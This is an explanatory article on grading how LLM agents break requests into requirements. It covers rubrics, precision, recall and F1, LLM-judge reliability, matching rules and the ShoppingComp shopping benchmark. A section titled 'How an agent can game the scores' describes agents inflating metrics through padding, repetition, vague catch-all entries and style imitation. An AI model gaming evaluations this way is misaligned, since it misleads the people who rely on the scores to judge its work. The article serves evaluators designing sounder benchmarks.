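# Grading how LLM agents break down a request: correctness and coverage against a reference rubric

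## What is graded: the agent's list of requirements

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue and answer text. An LLM agent is a system built around such a model that can also search the web, run code or fill in forms. It keeps working until it finishes the task or gives up. People give agents tasks in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out, so many agents start by turning the request into a list of smaller requirements to work from. If the list is wrong, the agent can do everything else well and still deliver the wrong thing.

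Some researchers now grade this list in its own right. They compare it with a reference list that people have written or checked, to see whether each of the agent's requirements is correct and whether together they cover everything on the reference list. An agent's list can contain only correct requirements but miss half of the request, or cover the whole request but add conditions that the user never set.

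### From request to requirements

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an LLM agent as a model in a loop that plans how to make progress, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and repeats. Software around the model, called the harness, runs the loop by turning the model's text into actions and feeding the results back as new text. The textbook definition in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) is agentic LLM = LLM + harness. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bare model keeps no lasting memory and cannot act on anything outside itself.

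Reid and colleagues use "plan" to mean text that would count as planning if a person had produced it, without implying human-like understanding. The same caution applies to an agent's "reading" of a request, since graders see and grade only the agent's list of requirements.

Suppose someone with a cat, a bad back and $300 asks a shopping agent for a cordless vacuum for a small flat. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT*, the announcement of a real shopping agent, gives a similar sample request: "Find the quietest cordless stick vacuum for a small apartment". Product pages don't list whether a vacuum suits someone with a bad back, so the agent has to turn that phrase into something it can check, such as a weight limit. *ShoppingComp* (Tou, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method) for shopping agents, gives similar examples. "Suitable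 for elderly use" may imply a weight limit, a power rating or a safety certificate, and a rice cooker for a family of three to four needs a capacity of around three litres.

Unstated requirements are one reason to break a request down. Another is that small problems are easier than large ones, a view that *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) quotes from the research literature in its entry on how agents decompose tasks. The same entry shows that "decomposing" can mean different things. Some agents write a list of steps, such as "search for cordless vacuums, then read the reviews". Others write conditions the result must meet, such as "lifts cat hair". This section is about the conditions. A *sub-demand* is a requirement the agent derives from the user's request, and the *breakdown* is the full list of sub-demands for one request.

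Some evidence suggests that agents struggle with unstated requirements. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested seven models on 662 shopping tasks over a catalogue of real Amazon products. On average, the models recommended a correct product 51.8% of the time when the opening request left at most one requirement implicit, but only 27.2% of the time when it left three or more implicit. Adding explicit requirements had no such effect. The benchmark graded the chosen product, not a breakdown of the request, so the drop is consistent with models misreading requests but does not establish that they do.

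### Rubrics, and what a single score hides

A rubric is a scoring guide. Liu, Jin and colleagues, in *The Rules of the Game*, a survey from May 2026, trace the idea to education, where a rubric tells the marker which aspects of an answer to assess and what stronger or weaker work looks like on each. For LLMs, a rubric is usually a list of items, each with a description and sometimes a weight. The grader gives item *j* a score *c*ⱼ between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the item's weight *w*ⱼ, and divides the total by the sum of the weights:

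score = (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*c*ₖ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₖ)

Liu and colleagues call a rubric *analytic* if it scores each item separately in this way, and *holistic* if it gives the whole output a single score.

The separate item scores show which items an answer failed, which the total does not. For example, if a rubric has three items with weights 2, 1 and 1, an answer that fails only the heavy item scores 2/4. An answer that fails only the two light items gets the same score, although the two answers have no failure in common.

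In tests by Du and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 satisfied 76.6% of all rubric items and OpenAI's GPT-5 satisfied 76.1%. Du and colleagues also tagged each item by where the agent could find the requirement: in the request, in a stored profile of the user, or in the user's reply to a clarifying question. On requirements from the profile, Opus 4.6 reached 72.8% and GPT-5 only 58.6%. On requirements in the request, GPT-5 was ahead, by 85.7% to 80.6%. Someone who wanted to improve GPT-5 as a shopping agent could use these separate scores, but not the total, to decide where to start. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish a profile of scores next to the total, because two agents with the same total can fail on different work.

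All-or-nothing scoring loses even more information. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) wrote 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria in total. They count a prompt as passed only if the answer meets all of its criteria, so an answer that meets 28 of 30 fails just as one that meets 15 does. The best model on their leaderboard in June 2026 passed 40.4% of the prompts. That figure doesn't show whether the other answers missed one criterion or ten, so Mehta and colleagues also look at the criteria one by one.

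The *reference rubric* is the list of requirements, written or checked by people, that serves as the standard for one request. Each entry is a *reference item*. *Correctness* is whether the request and the reference rubric support a given sub-demand, and *coverage* is whether the breakdown expresses a given reference item.

### Reading, actions and output

Rubrics can grade an agent's reading of the request, its actions, or its final output. In the vacuum case, the reading goes wrong if the agent never lists weight as a requirement. The actions go wrong if it lists weight but never looks up what any of the machines weigh. The output goes wrong if it finds the weights and recommends a heavy machine anyway. All three failures leave the buyer with a vacuum that is too heavy, but each needs a different fix.

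Many rubrics grade the output. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research questions and write reports, the grader marks each rubric item as pass or fail on the finished report and takes a weighted average. A report that omits a requirement loses credit for it, whatever the reason for the omission.

Other rubrics also cover the agent's actions. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate a computer through its screen, separates which task requirements the agent fulfilled from how it did the work, because a successful run can contain needless detours or unintended changes, and a run that the environment blocks near the end can contain useful finished parts. Du and colleagues found a related mismatch between actions and results in their shopping tasks, where almost every model correctly opened the user's profile but often chose products that failed the requirements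 in it.

An agent's actions alone often don't show why it failed, though. Mehta and colleagues describe a simulated company in which an agent searched only for "fulfilled" orders, although the task also specified "paid" and "pending" ones. They class this as a planning failure. The agent may never have registered the other two kinds of order, or it may have registered them and then lost track of them. The search looks the same in both cases, but a written breakdown would show which happened. *AgentRx* (2026), which sorts agent failures by cause, has a category for misreading the user's goal or constraints, separate from misreading a tool's output and from system failures. But it assigns the category by looking back over the whole run, and the category also includes the wrong steps that follow from the misreading.

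Grading the breakdown isolates how the agent read the request, at least as far as the agent has written it down. The agent's list and the standard must come from different places, because an agent that forgot about weight would get full marks against its own list. The two are easy to confuse in *RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which trains a research agent to work in four stages: Plan, Research, Review and Answer. In the Plan stage, the agent analyses the explicit and implicit needs behind a question and writes its own criteria for a good answer, which then guide its searching and writing. These criteria resemble a breakdown and have the form of a rubric, but *RubricEM* never uses them to score the agent's run. It applies separate scoring rubrics to each stage instead. The scoring rubric for the Plan stage comes from another model, which compares several attempts at the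 same question. No person has written or checked that rubric, so it is not a reference rubric in the sense above.

People who write rubrics can misread a request too. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric author who takes the request literally will reward lists of beginner's vocabulary.

### Judges and measures

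Comparing lists by hand is slow. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) needed about 500 hours of skilled human work to label whether an output satisfied a rubric item in 2,458 cases. Most benchmarks therefore use an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to make the grading decisions. Liu and colleagues describe the rubric as the standard and the judge as the evaluator. A judge can also work without a rubric, and having a rubric does not make it reliable. In one example from Peng and colleagues, a user asks a coding assistant to paste a secret key, and the assistant refuses but reveals a hidden rule from its instructions. The rubric item is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing those instructions. The LLM judge passed the answer because the assistant had kept the key secret, but the human verdict was a fail.

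Three measures describe how well one list matches another. *Precision* is the share of the agent's list that is right, and *recall* is the share of the reference list that the agent's list includes. Suppose a search for books on a subject returns ten titles, a librarian's list has eight, and four titles are on both. Precision is 4/10, or 0.40, and recall is 4/8, or 0.50. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.44 here. F1 stays near the lower of the two values. With a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1, F1 is 0.18, while a plain average would be 0.55.

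For a breakdown, precision is the share of sub-demands that are correct, and recall is the share of reference items that the breakdown covers. Book titles match one to one, so the same four titles count in both fractions. Requirements often do not match one to one, so the number of correct sub-demands can differ from the number of reference items covered.

Whether a judge can be trusted is a separate question with its own measures. Suppose a human grader passes 90 of 100 items and fails 10. Judge A passes 85 of the 90 and fails 5 of the 10, while Judge B passes all 100.

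| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 72% | 50% |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. It is 90% for both judges, even though Judge B did not assess the items.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Judge A and the human each pass 90 of the 100 items, so two graders passing items at random at those rates would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. Judge A's kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. For Judge B, observed and chance agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0.

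*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the judge's accuracy on items the human passed and its accuracy on items the human failed. These two accuracies are 94% and 50% for Judge A, and 100% and 0% for Judge B.

The same percentage agreement can therefore mean different things. Two groups of human annotators in the study by Peng and colleagues agreed on 90.4% of items, about the same as Judge A, but with a kappa of 0.808. Their chance agreement works out to about 50%, compared with 82% for Judge A, so the annotators' 90% is a much stronger result.

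### The vacuum request

For the person with the cat, the bad back and $300, a reference rubric might contain these items:

- R1: cordless
- R2: stores in a small space
- R3: lifts cat hair and does not clog with it
- R4: light enough for a bad back
- R5: costs at most $300

The agent produces this breakdown:

- D1: runs on a battery without a cord
- D2: lifts cat hair
- D3: brush does not clog with cat hair
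- D4: costs at most $200
- D5: has a HEPA filter (a fine filter that traps dust and allergens)

Both lists have five entries, and at a glance the second looks like a sensible shopping list. What exactly is wrong with it?

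## How correctness and coverage are judged and scored

The vacuum breakdown adds requirements the user never set, namely a $200 limit and a HEPA filter. It also leaves out ones the user does have: small storage, low weight and the right budget. A grader finds the additions by going through the agent's list, and the omissions by going through the reference rubric.

### Two passes over two lists

Grading takes three steps:

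1. *Correctness pass.* Take each sub-demand in turn and compare it with the request and the whole reference rubric. Mark it correct if they support it.
2. *Coverage pass.* Take each reference item in turn and compare it with the whole breakdown. Mark it covered if the breakdown expresses it.
3. *Scores.* Compute precision (correct sub-demands / all sub-demands) and recall (covered reference items / all reference items), and combine them into F1.

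Under one strict definition of "support" and "express", a sub-demand is correct if it states a reference item, or one complete part of it, without making it stricter or looser. A breakdown covers a reference item if its sub-demands, alone or together, state the whole item at the same strictness.

| Entry | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| D1: battery, no cord | Correct | Same requirement as R1 |
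| D2: lifts cat hair | Correct | One part of R3 |
| D3: does not clog | Correct | The other part of R3 |
| D4: at most $200 | Incorrect | Stricter than R5 |
| D5: HEPA filter | Incorrect | Not in the request or the rubric |
| R1: cordless | Covered | D1 |
| R2: small storage | Not covered | No sub-demand about storage |
| R3: lifts cat hair, does not clog | Covered | D2 and D3 together |
| R4: light enough | Not covered | No sub-demand about weight |
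| R5: at most $300 | Not covered | D4 sets a different limit |

Precision is 3/5, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 0.48.

The grader has to check both lists. Checking only the agent's five entries would miss R2 and R4, which match nothing on the agent's list, and checking only the reference items would miss D5. The grader also cannot divide a single count of matches by the length of each list, because D2 and D3 share a reference item, so the three correct sub-demands cover only two reference items.

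Most of the theory behind these scores comes from two related problems, comparing a model's rubric with an expert's and comparing a long answer with a set of reference facts. *Beyond Precision* (2026), which covers long factual answers, also defines recall and precision over separate sets. Recall measures how many reference facts the answer includes, and precision measures how many of the answer's claims the retrieved evidence supports. Tou and colleagues apply the two passes to breakdowns of shopping requests, with a separate judge prompt for each pass.

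An agent may also return no breakdown, which makes precision 0/0. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which scores lists of sentences that models extract from texts, sets precision to zero in that case and sets F1 to zero when precision and recall are both zero. Without such a convention, a benchmark might drop the request from its average, and an agent could raise its score by returning nothing for hard requests.

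### One-to-one and joint matching

The coverage pass above lets D2 and D3 cover R3 together. Many scoring programs instead use one-to-one matching, in which each entry can belong to at most one pair. Under the strict definition, D1 and R1 are then the only pair in the vacuum example, because D2 and D3 each state only half of R3. Precision and recall both fall to 1/5, although the agent identified the full cat-hair requirement.

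A looser one-to-one rule could accept D2 as close enough to R3. D3 would then go unmatched and count as an error, so both scores would be 2/5. But an agent that never addressed clogging would get the same credit for R3.

One-to-one matching also needs a way to choose the pairs. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* accepts sufficiently similar pairs in order from most to least similar, skipping any pair with an entry already in use. This can miss matches. Suppose A has a similarity of 0.9 to X and 0.8 to Y, while B is similar enough only to X, at 0.8. The program pairs A with X first, which leaves B and Y unmatched. Pairing A with Y and B with X would have produced two matches. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Challenges in Multimedia Event Extraction* (2026) instead uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best set of pairs overall.

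That paper also shows why researchers restrict matching. It compares the objects a model finds in images with a reference list. When one reference object could match any number of predictions, overlapping labels such as "person" and "suit" counted as several correct answers, which inflated the scores. Repeating "cordless" in four different wordings would inflate a breakdown's score in the same way.

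For coverage, though, joint matching is closer to what the grader wants to know. Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2025), in *LongRecall*, define recall in this way for facts in long answers. In the terms used here, their formula is

recall = (1/*M*) × Σᵢ [some subset of the breakdown covers reference item *i*]

where *M* is the number of reference items, and the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The difficulty is the number of subsets. Five sub-demands have 31 non-empty subsets, and fifteen have 32,767. Ardestani and colleagues avoid checking them all by first selecting the generated facts that resemble the reference fact in wording or meaning. If no single candidate is enough, an LLM looks for the smallest group that covers the fact together.

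A simpler solution is to show the judge the whole breakdown and ask about one reference item at a time. The vacuum example then needs five questions for coverage and five for correctness, instead of 25 to check every possible pair. The results can differ from the subset formula if the agent lists two price limits, such as "at most $300" and "at most $200". The subset formula gives credit because the $300 entry alone covers R5, but the breakdown as a whole limits the search to $200. The judge needs an instruction for such cases, and reading the breakdown as a whole seems better if it will guide a search.

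Some methods replace yes-or-no verdicts with degrees of similarity. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) has an LLM rate each pair of generated and reference criteria from 0 to 9, and each criterion keeps the rating of its best match. Precision is the average over the generated criteria and recall is the average over the reference criteria, both rescaled from 0 to 1. This gives partial credit, but no extra credit when two generated criteria together cover more of a reference criterion than either does alone. If D2 and D3 are each rated 5 against R3, R3 scores 5/9, the same as if the agent had listed only one of them.

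*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) instead compares the two lists in one prompt. The judge considers whether one rubric as a whole expresses the concerns of the other, and rates recall and precision from 0 to 10. This allows several items to cover a requirement jointly, but a recall of 6 doesn't identify which requirements are missing.

### Entailment and equivalence

D4 and R5 both limit the price, at $200 and $300. Whether D4 covers R5 depends on what counts as a match.

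One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Every vacuum that costs at most $200 also costs at most $300, so D4 entails R5. If coverage requires only entailment, the breakdown covers R5 and recall rises to 3/5. If coverage requires *equivalence*, which is entailment in both directions, recall stays at 2/5 because a $250 vacuum meets R5 but not D4.

*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga et al., 2026) uses entailment for both passes, in opposite directions. For recall, or coverage, the judge decides whether the whole generated rubric entails each reference requirement. For precision, or correctness, it decides whether the whole reference rubric entails each generated requirement. D4 is incorrect under this test because the reference's $300 limit does not entail D4's stricter $200 limit. D4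 still earns credit for coverage, since a $200 limit entails a $300 limit.

A limit that is too loose has the opposite result. The reference rubric entails "costs at most $400", so that sub-demand would count as correct but would not cover R5. An agent that followed it could overspend by $100.

Measuring recall by entailment can also reward conditions that rule out every suitable product. For example, no vacuum costs both at most $200 and at least $500, so a breakdown with both conditions entails every requirement, including "cordless" and "light enough for a bad back". Strictly applied, the test gives this useless breakdown full recall, though an LLM judge would probably not reason so literally.

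*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of equivalence to compare generated rubrics with human ones. Two criteria match only if they would accept or reject essentially the same answers in practice. The generated criterion must check the same constraint and must not be significantly broader or vaguer, so a check for "quality" does not match a check for Markdown formatting. In the vacuum case, the test would be whether D4 and R5 accept the same machines, and they disagree on every machine priced between $200 and $300.

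However, requiring full equivalence between single entries is too strict for the correctness pass. D2 is not equivalent to R3, because a vacuum can lift cat hair and still clog, but it counts as correct under the definition used here because it is a complete part of R3. "$400" does not count as correct, because it misstates R5. Logically, dropping "does not clog" and raising the limit to $400 are the same kind of change, since both let more machines qualify. Treating them differently is a convention that the judge's instructions have to spell out.

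Entailment is a suitable rule if the only concern is whether a product that satisfies the breakdown will also satisfy the user. Equivalence is the better test of whether the agent understood the request, because an agent that searches below $200 may miss the best vacuum if it costs $280.

### The size of the entries

If the agent had merged D2 and D3 into "lifts cat hair without clogging", the breakdown would have four entries, two of them correct. Precision would fall from 3/5 to 2/4 with no change in content. Splitting D1 into "runs on a battery" and "has no cord" instead would raise precision to 4/6.

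Recall likewise depends on how the rubric's author divides the reference items. If R3 were split into two items, the breakdown would cover three of six instead of two of five. One-to-one matching would then work too, since D2 and D3 would each have their own item to match.

The problem is worst when the entries in one list are broader than those in the other. *PaperTrail* (2026) compares claims that a model extracts from research papers with broader reference claims. According to the paper, its precision scores are probably too low, because a valid narrow claim may not match any of the broader ones. Ardestani and colleagues therefore divide both lists to the same level of detail. Chen and colleagues split both rubrics into single constraints before comparing them, and they instruct the model that splits the expert rubric not to add any requirements.

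It isn't obvious where splitting should stop. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) calls the definition of an atomic claim contentious and settles on a fact that can't be divided further without losing meaning. "Light enough for a bad back" could count as one requirement or be split into two, a limit on the total weight and a limit on the weight in the user's hand. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) tests several ways of splitting a text and takes the score from the best one as the most reliable estimate of the text's "true" precision.

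Another solution is to keep the entries as they are but count them differently. In image analysis, a program may mark one long object as several adjacent fragments. *Redefining Instance Matching* (2026) describes a rule that counts all the fragments of one reference object as a single correct prediction. Under this rule, D2 and D3 count as one correct entry, and precision is 2/4 whether or not the agent merges them. The rule doesn't apply to incorrect entries, so an agent that splits its HEPA requirement into two still scores lower than one that doesn't.

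The following table gives the scores for the vacuum request under the different rules and wordings. The agent's understanding of the request is the same in every row.

| Rule or wording | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint matching, strict definitions | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0.48 |
| One-to-one matching | 1/5 | 1/5 | 0.20 |
| Coverage by entailment | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| D2 and D3 merged | 2/4 | 2/5 | 0.44 |
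| R3 split into two items | 3/5 | 3/6 | 0.55 |

Differences of this size also occur with real rubrics. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had three models write rubrics for 105 health questions and compared them with physicians' rubrics. F1 was around 0.5 with similarity ratings from 0 to 9, but fell to as low as 0.1 when a match required one criterion to entail another. Entailment is looser than equivalence but much stricter than a similarity rating. Under the similarity ratings, the models' F1 scores differed by at most 0.04, so the matching rule affected the score about ten times as much as the choice of model. F1 scores from two benchmarks are therefore hardly comparable unless both use the same matching rule.

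### How an agent can game the scores

An agent can score high on one measure without understanding the request. The agent need not intend this, because developers also train models to raise such scores, and training can reinforce any behavior that does so.

The easiest way to raise recall is to list everything. *A Controlled Candidate-Set Benchmark for Offline Satellite-Security Plan Decomposition* (Oliveira, Teske and Matias, 2026) tested small models on breaking a security objective into steps, using a list of eight candidate techniques that included all the right ones. A program that copied all eight had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.40.

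F1 only partly guards against copying the whole list, which still scores 0.57. In the main test by Oliveira and colleagues, on six cases, the average precision and recall of a model with 1.5 billion parameters give an F1 of about 0.43 in its best set-up, lower than copying the list scores. A model with 7 billion parameters reached about 0.72 in the same test, and the smaller model reached about 0.58 in a further test on 24 cases. Copying scores well because the list is short and two-fifths of it is right. An agent that writes its own requirements has no such list, and each wild guess lowers its precision further.

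An agent can raise its precision by listing only what it is sure of. If it had written only D1, its precision would be 1/1, but its recall would be 1/5 and its F1 0.33, below the original breakdown's 0.48. The coverage pass is therefore enough to keep this strategy from improving F1.

Repetition is harder to stop. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied the usual method for checking facts in long answers, which splits an answer into claims and reports the share that a source supports. A biography that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times can get a perfect score, and the paper found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily exceed 80%. F1 doesn't prevent this in a breakdown. If the agent adds "needs no power cord" and "works away from a socket" to its five entries, precision rises from 3/5 to 5/7 and F1 from 0.48 to 0.51, even though the added entries contain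 nothing new.

Jiang and colleagues filter the claims before scoring. They give less obvious claims more weight, then select the set with the largest total weight in which no claim entails another. "Is a vacuum cleaner" would get almost no weight, and only one of the three statements about the cord would remain. Dhole and Agichtein instead measure redundancy separately, as the share of pairs in the generated list that are too similar. The image-analysis rule also handles redundancy, because it counts all restatements of a reference item together as one.

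Vague wording can inflate both precision and recall. A lenient judge might accept "meets all of the user's needs" as correct, since the user does want that, and also count it as covering R1 to R5. That one sentence would then score 1 on precision, recall and F1. Only the matching rule can prevent this. The sentence fails Zhang and colleagues' test because it is far broader than any reference item, and Tou and colleagues instruct their judge to reject vague entries in both passes.

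All of these defences assume that the judge applies the rules. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a competition entry for writing fact-checking articles. Part of the score came from a small language model that tested for entailment in both directions between the generated article and a human-written one. But the model responded to surface wording, so the most effective way to raise that part of the score was to imitate the style of the human articles, whether or not the facts matched.

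### F1, all-or-nothing scores and weights

F1 suits comparisons between agents or between versions of one agent, because it rises with each additional correct requirement. It treats precision and recall alike, though, and users may not. A missing weight limit could leave someone with a vacuum they cannot lift, while an unnecessary HEPA filter mainly narrows the choice. A more general formula allows for this:

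Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 this is F1, and a larger β gives recall more influence. With β = 2 the vacuum breakdown scores 0.43, lower than its F1 because its recall is lower than its precision. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses F2 for legal answers.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a breakdown passes only if every sub-demand is correct and it covers every reference item. Merging, splitting or repeating correct entries no longer affects the result, since a single error fails the breakdown however many correct entries it has. The vacuum breakdown fails on both correctness and coverage, which a grader can record with a label next to the result.

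This kind of score suits tasks where one mistake spoils the outcome, but full marks become much harder to earn as rubrics grow. If an agent has a 90% chance of covering each item, independently of the others, it covers all of a five-item rubric 59% of the time and all of a ten-item rubric only 35% of the time. An agent can therefore score much lower on long requests even if it handles each requirement equally well. The score also suits only rubrics in which every item is essential. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes fact-checking systems that accept a claim only if a source supports every part of it. The paper attributes a slight drop in their performance to this rule, because some parts were inessential and hard to verify.

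Weights are a compromise between the two. They apply to recall as in any weighted rubric. If R4 has a weight of 4 because of the user's back and the other items have a weight of 1, the vacuum breakdown's recall falls from 2/5 to 2/8. An agent that covered only R4 would have a recall of 4/8.

Precision is harder to weight because the weights belong to the reference items, and an invented requirement such as D5 matches none of them. Rubrics for medical answers, including those that Dhole and Agichtein study, partly solve this with negative points for specific harmful behaviour. The vacuum rubric could deduct points for any price limit below $300, but only if its writer anticipated that mistake. Otherwise the grader has to estimate the harm of each addition separately, for example by counting how many suitable vacuums it rules out.

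A benchmark's overall score also depends on how it combines results from many requests. Suppose an agent's breakdowns cover one of two items for one request and nine of ten for another. The average of the two recalls is 0.70, but if the grader pools all the items, recall is 10/12, or 0.83. Averaging weights every request equally, while pooling weights each request by its number of items.

The order of the calculation can change F1 even more. If an agent has precision 1.0 and recall 0.2 on one request, and the reverse on another, its F1 is 0.33 on each, so its average F1 is also 0.33. If the grader averages precision and recall across the requests first, both are 0.6, and the F1 computed from them is 0.6, which hides the agent's poor performance on both requests.

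## How the ShoppingComp benchmark grades shopping agents

ShoppingComp applies the two passes to breakdowns that real models produce. Tou and colleagues at ByteDance released it in November 2025 and changed much of it in February 2026. The February version has 145 tasks and 558 reference items. Its score for breakdowns is called Scenario Coverage, although it includes precision as well as recall. Separate scores cover the products the agent recommends, its reasons for recommending them, and its safety warnings.

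*CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight shopping benchmarks, including its own. It rates five of them, including ShoppingComp, as fully checking whether the agent understood the user's goal. The benchmark by Du and colleagues gets only partial credit because it scores the chosen product, which tests that understanding indirectly.

### The tasks and their rubrics

For many of the requests, Tou and colleagues picked products on sale with detailed specifications, took attributes such as capacity and power, and had an LLM write a request expressing the need behind them. Human annotators then checked that the request was realistic. Experts based other requests on conversations with consumers. The remaining requests contain a safety trap. For example, a user wants a microwave and mentions their stainless-steel baking pans.

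Experts and LLMs drafted rubric items for each request. Annotators checked every item and merged the valid ones into the final rubric. Building the whole benchmark, including the search for suitable products, took 35 experts about 1,000 hours and 15 annotators about 3,000 hours.

The rubric items can be long. In one task, a gamer wants a monitor that doesn't blur or tear during fast turns. The matching item requires a refresh rate of at least 120 Hz on every gaming input and 144 Hz on the PC input, a response time of at most 2 milliseconds, and protection against tearing. An agent could reasonably split this item into three or four requirements.

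Tou and colleagues then removed near-duplicates, requests with more than ten valid products, and requests that most of the tested agents solved. The remaining tasks are harder than everyday shopping, so agents probably score lower on them than they would on ordinary requests.

The November version had 120 tasks and 1,026 reference items, or 8.6 per task. The February version has 3.8 per task, so omitting a single item lowers an agent's recall on that task by about a quarter.

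### How the agent writes its breakdown

ShoppingComp doesn't ask for the breakdown before the search. The agent receives the request, searches the web, and returns its answer in a fixed format. For each candidate product it fills in a checklist, and each entry on the checklist has three fields:

- a demand, defined as "An atomic requirement broken down from the user's needs"
- a reason why the product does or does not meet it
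- a verdict of yes or no

The demands on these checklists are the agent's breakdown of the request. "Atomic" means that each entry should contain a single requirement, so the format pushes agents towards short entries like D2 and D3 in the vacuum example.

The agent writes the checklist alongside a product it has already found, so the list may differ from the requirements that guided the search. For example, an agent that recommends a heavy vacuum can leave weight off the checklist. Low recall could mean that the agent never noticed the bad back, or that it noticed and later dropped the requirement.

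The format also allows demands only inside a product entry, so an agent that understands the request perfectly but lists no candidates returns no breakdown. If it lists five candidates, it writes up to five checklists, which the benchmark has to merge before scoring so that repeated entries don't count several times.

### The two judge prompts

Tou and colleagues use an LLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge. Each call covers one question, and the model outputs a detailed analysis and a score of 1 for a match or 0 for no match.

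| | Correctness prompt | Coverage prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Entry under test | One sub-demand | One reference item |
| Compared with | The request and all reference items | The request and the whole breakdown |
| Match | At least one reference item supports the sub-demand | The breakdown expresses every core constraint in the item |
| No match | The sub-demand is broader, narrower, vague or new | A constraint is missing, too strict, too loose or vague |

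The correctness prompt forbids both "expansion" and "reduction" of a requirement. In its example, a user wants something for horseback riding and the agent writes "riding". The judge must reject this, since cycling gear would also satisfy "riding". The judge must also reject any change that makes a suitable product easier or harder to find, such as the $200 limit in D4, and any requirement the user never set, such as the HEPA filter in D5.

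Under both prompts, vague entries such as "other requirements" never match anything. The correctness prompt also excludes loose summaries such as "easy to use" or "stylish design", so "comfortable" would not match "light enough for a bad back".

Agents may still infer product features from a need, as long as the inference is "reasonable and equivalent". That standard is hard to apply. For example, an agent might turn "light enough for a bad back" into "weighs at most 3 kg". No single weight is equivalent to the user's phrase, so a strict judge could reject every figure, even though agents are supposed to make such inferences. The judge can decide more reliably if the rubric includes a figure to compare against, as the monitor rubric does.

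The agent's instructions limit it to products released before September 2025, and some agents copy this limit into their checklists. Under the correctness prompt, the judge accepts this entry even though the user never mentioned the limit. Adding it to the vacuum breakdown would raise precision from 3/5 to 4/6 without improving the agent's understanding of the request.

### Do the two prompts fit together?

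Under the coverage prompt, one reference item may correspond to several sub-demands, so D2 ("lifts cat hair") and D3 ("brush does not clog with cat hair") can cover R3 together. But in the correctness pass, the judge grades D2 alone. D2 contains only half of R3, so the judge must decide whether it is a forbidden reduction.

The wording supports both answers. Under one rule, a sub-demand with several constraints matches if the reference supports all of them, and D2 easily meets that rule. The riding example also differs from D2, because there the agent changed the requirement, while D2 leaves its half of R3 unchanged. But another rule requires the sub-demand to describe the reference item clearly and concretely, and D2 does so only in part.

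The choice makes a large difference to the vacuum breakdown:

| Reading of the correctness prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sub-demand may state one complete part of an item | 3/5 | 2/5 | 0.48 |
| A sub-demand must state the whole item | 1/5 | 2/5 | 0.27 |

Under the stricter reading, D2 and D3 both count as errors in the correctness pass, yet together they earn full credit in the coverage pass. The agent would also lose points for following the instruction to write atomic requirements. The prompts are consistent only if "reduction" means weakening a constraint, not splitting an item across several entries. Adding a sentence to the correctness prompt could settle this, for example "A demand may state one complete constraint from a scenario that contains several."

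The published scores don't show which reading the judge used, and it may have switched between them. This makes precision the less certain of the two scores, especially for agents that split requirements into many small parts.

### What the scores show

These are the Scenario Coverage results from the February version for human experts and four models. The last column combines the two averages and may differ from an F1 averaged over tasks.

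| | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 from the averages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 97.92 | 97.88 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.71 | 89.80 | 88.2 |
| GPT-5 | 80.97 | 92.12 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o | 73.76 | 67.41 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 with thinking | 86.14 | 31.19 | 45.8 |

GPT-5 covers almost everything in the rubric, but about one in five of its sub-demands fails the correctness check. It may add conditions the user didn't set, as with the HEPA filter. It may also split reference items into parts that the judge rejects, which would lower precision but not recall. A developer would want to fix the first problem, while the second is a fault in the grading. Reading a sample of the rejected sub-demands would show which is more common.

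DeepSeek-v3.2 has the opposite profile. Its precision is close to GPT-5.2's, but it covers less than a third of the reference items, or about 1.2 of the 3.8 in an average task. It may write very short checklists, or it may often return no candidate products and therefore no checklist. In the second case, its recall on those tasks is zero, but its precision can stay high if the average leaves out empty breakdowns. Tou and colleagues did observe in November that models often abandon the search when products are hard to find. The low recall is therefore weak evidence that the model misreads requests.

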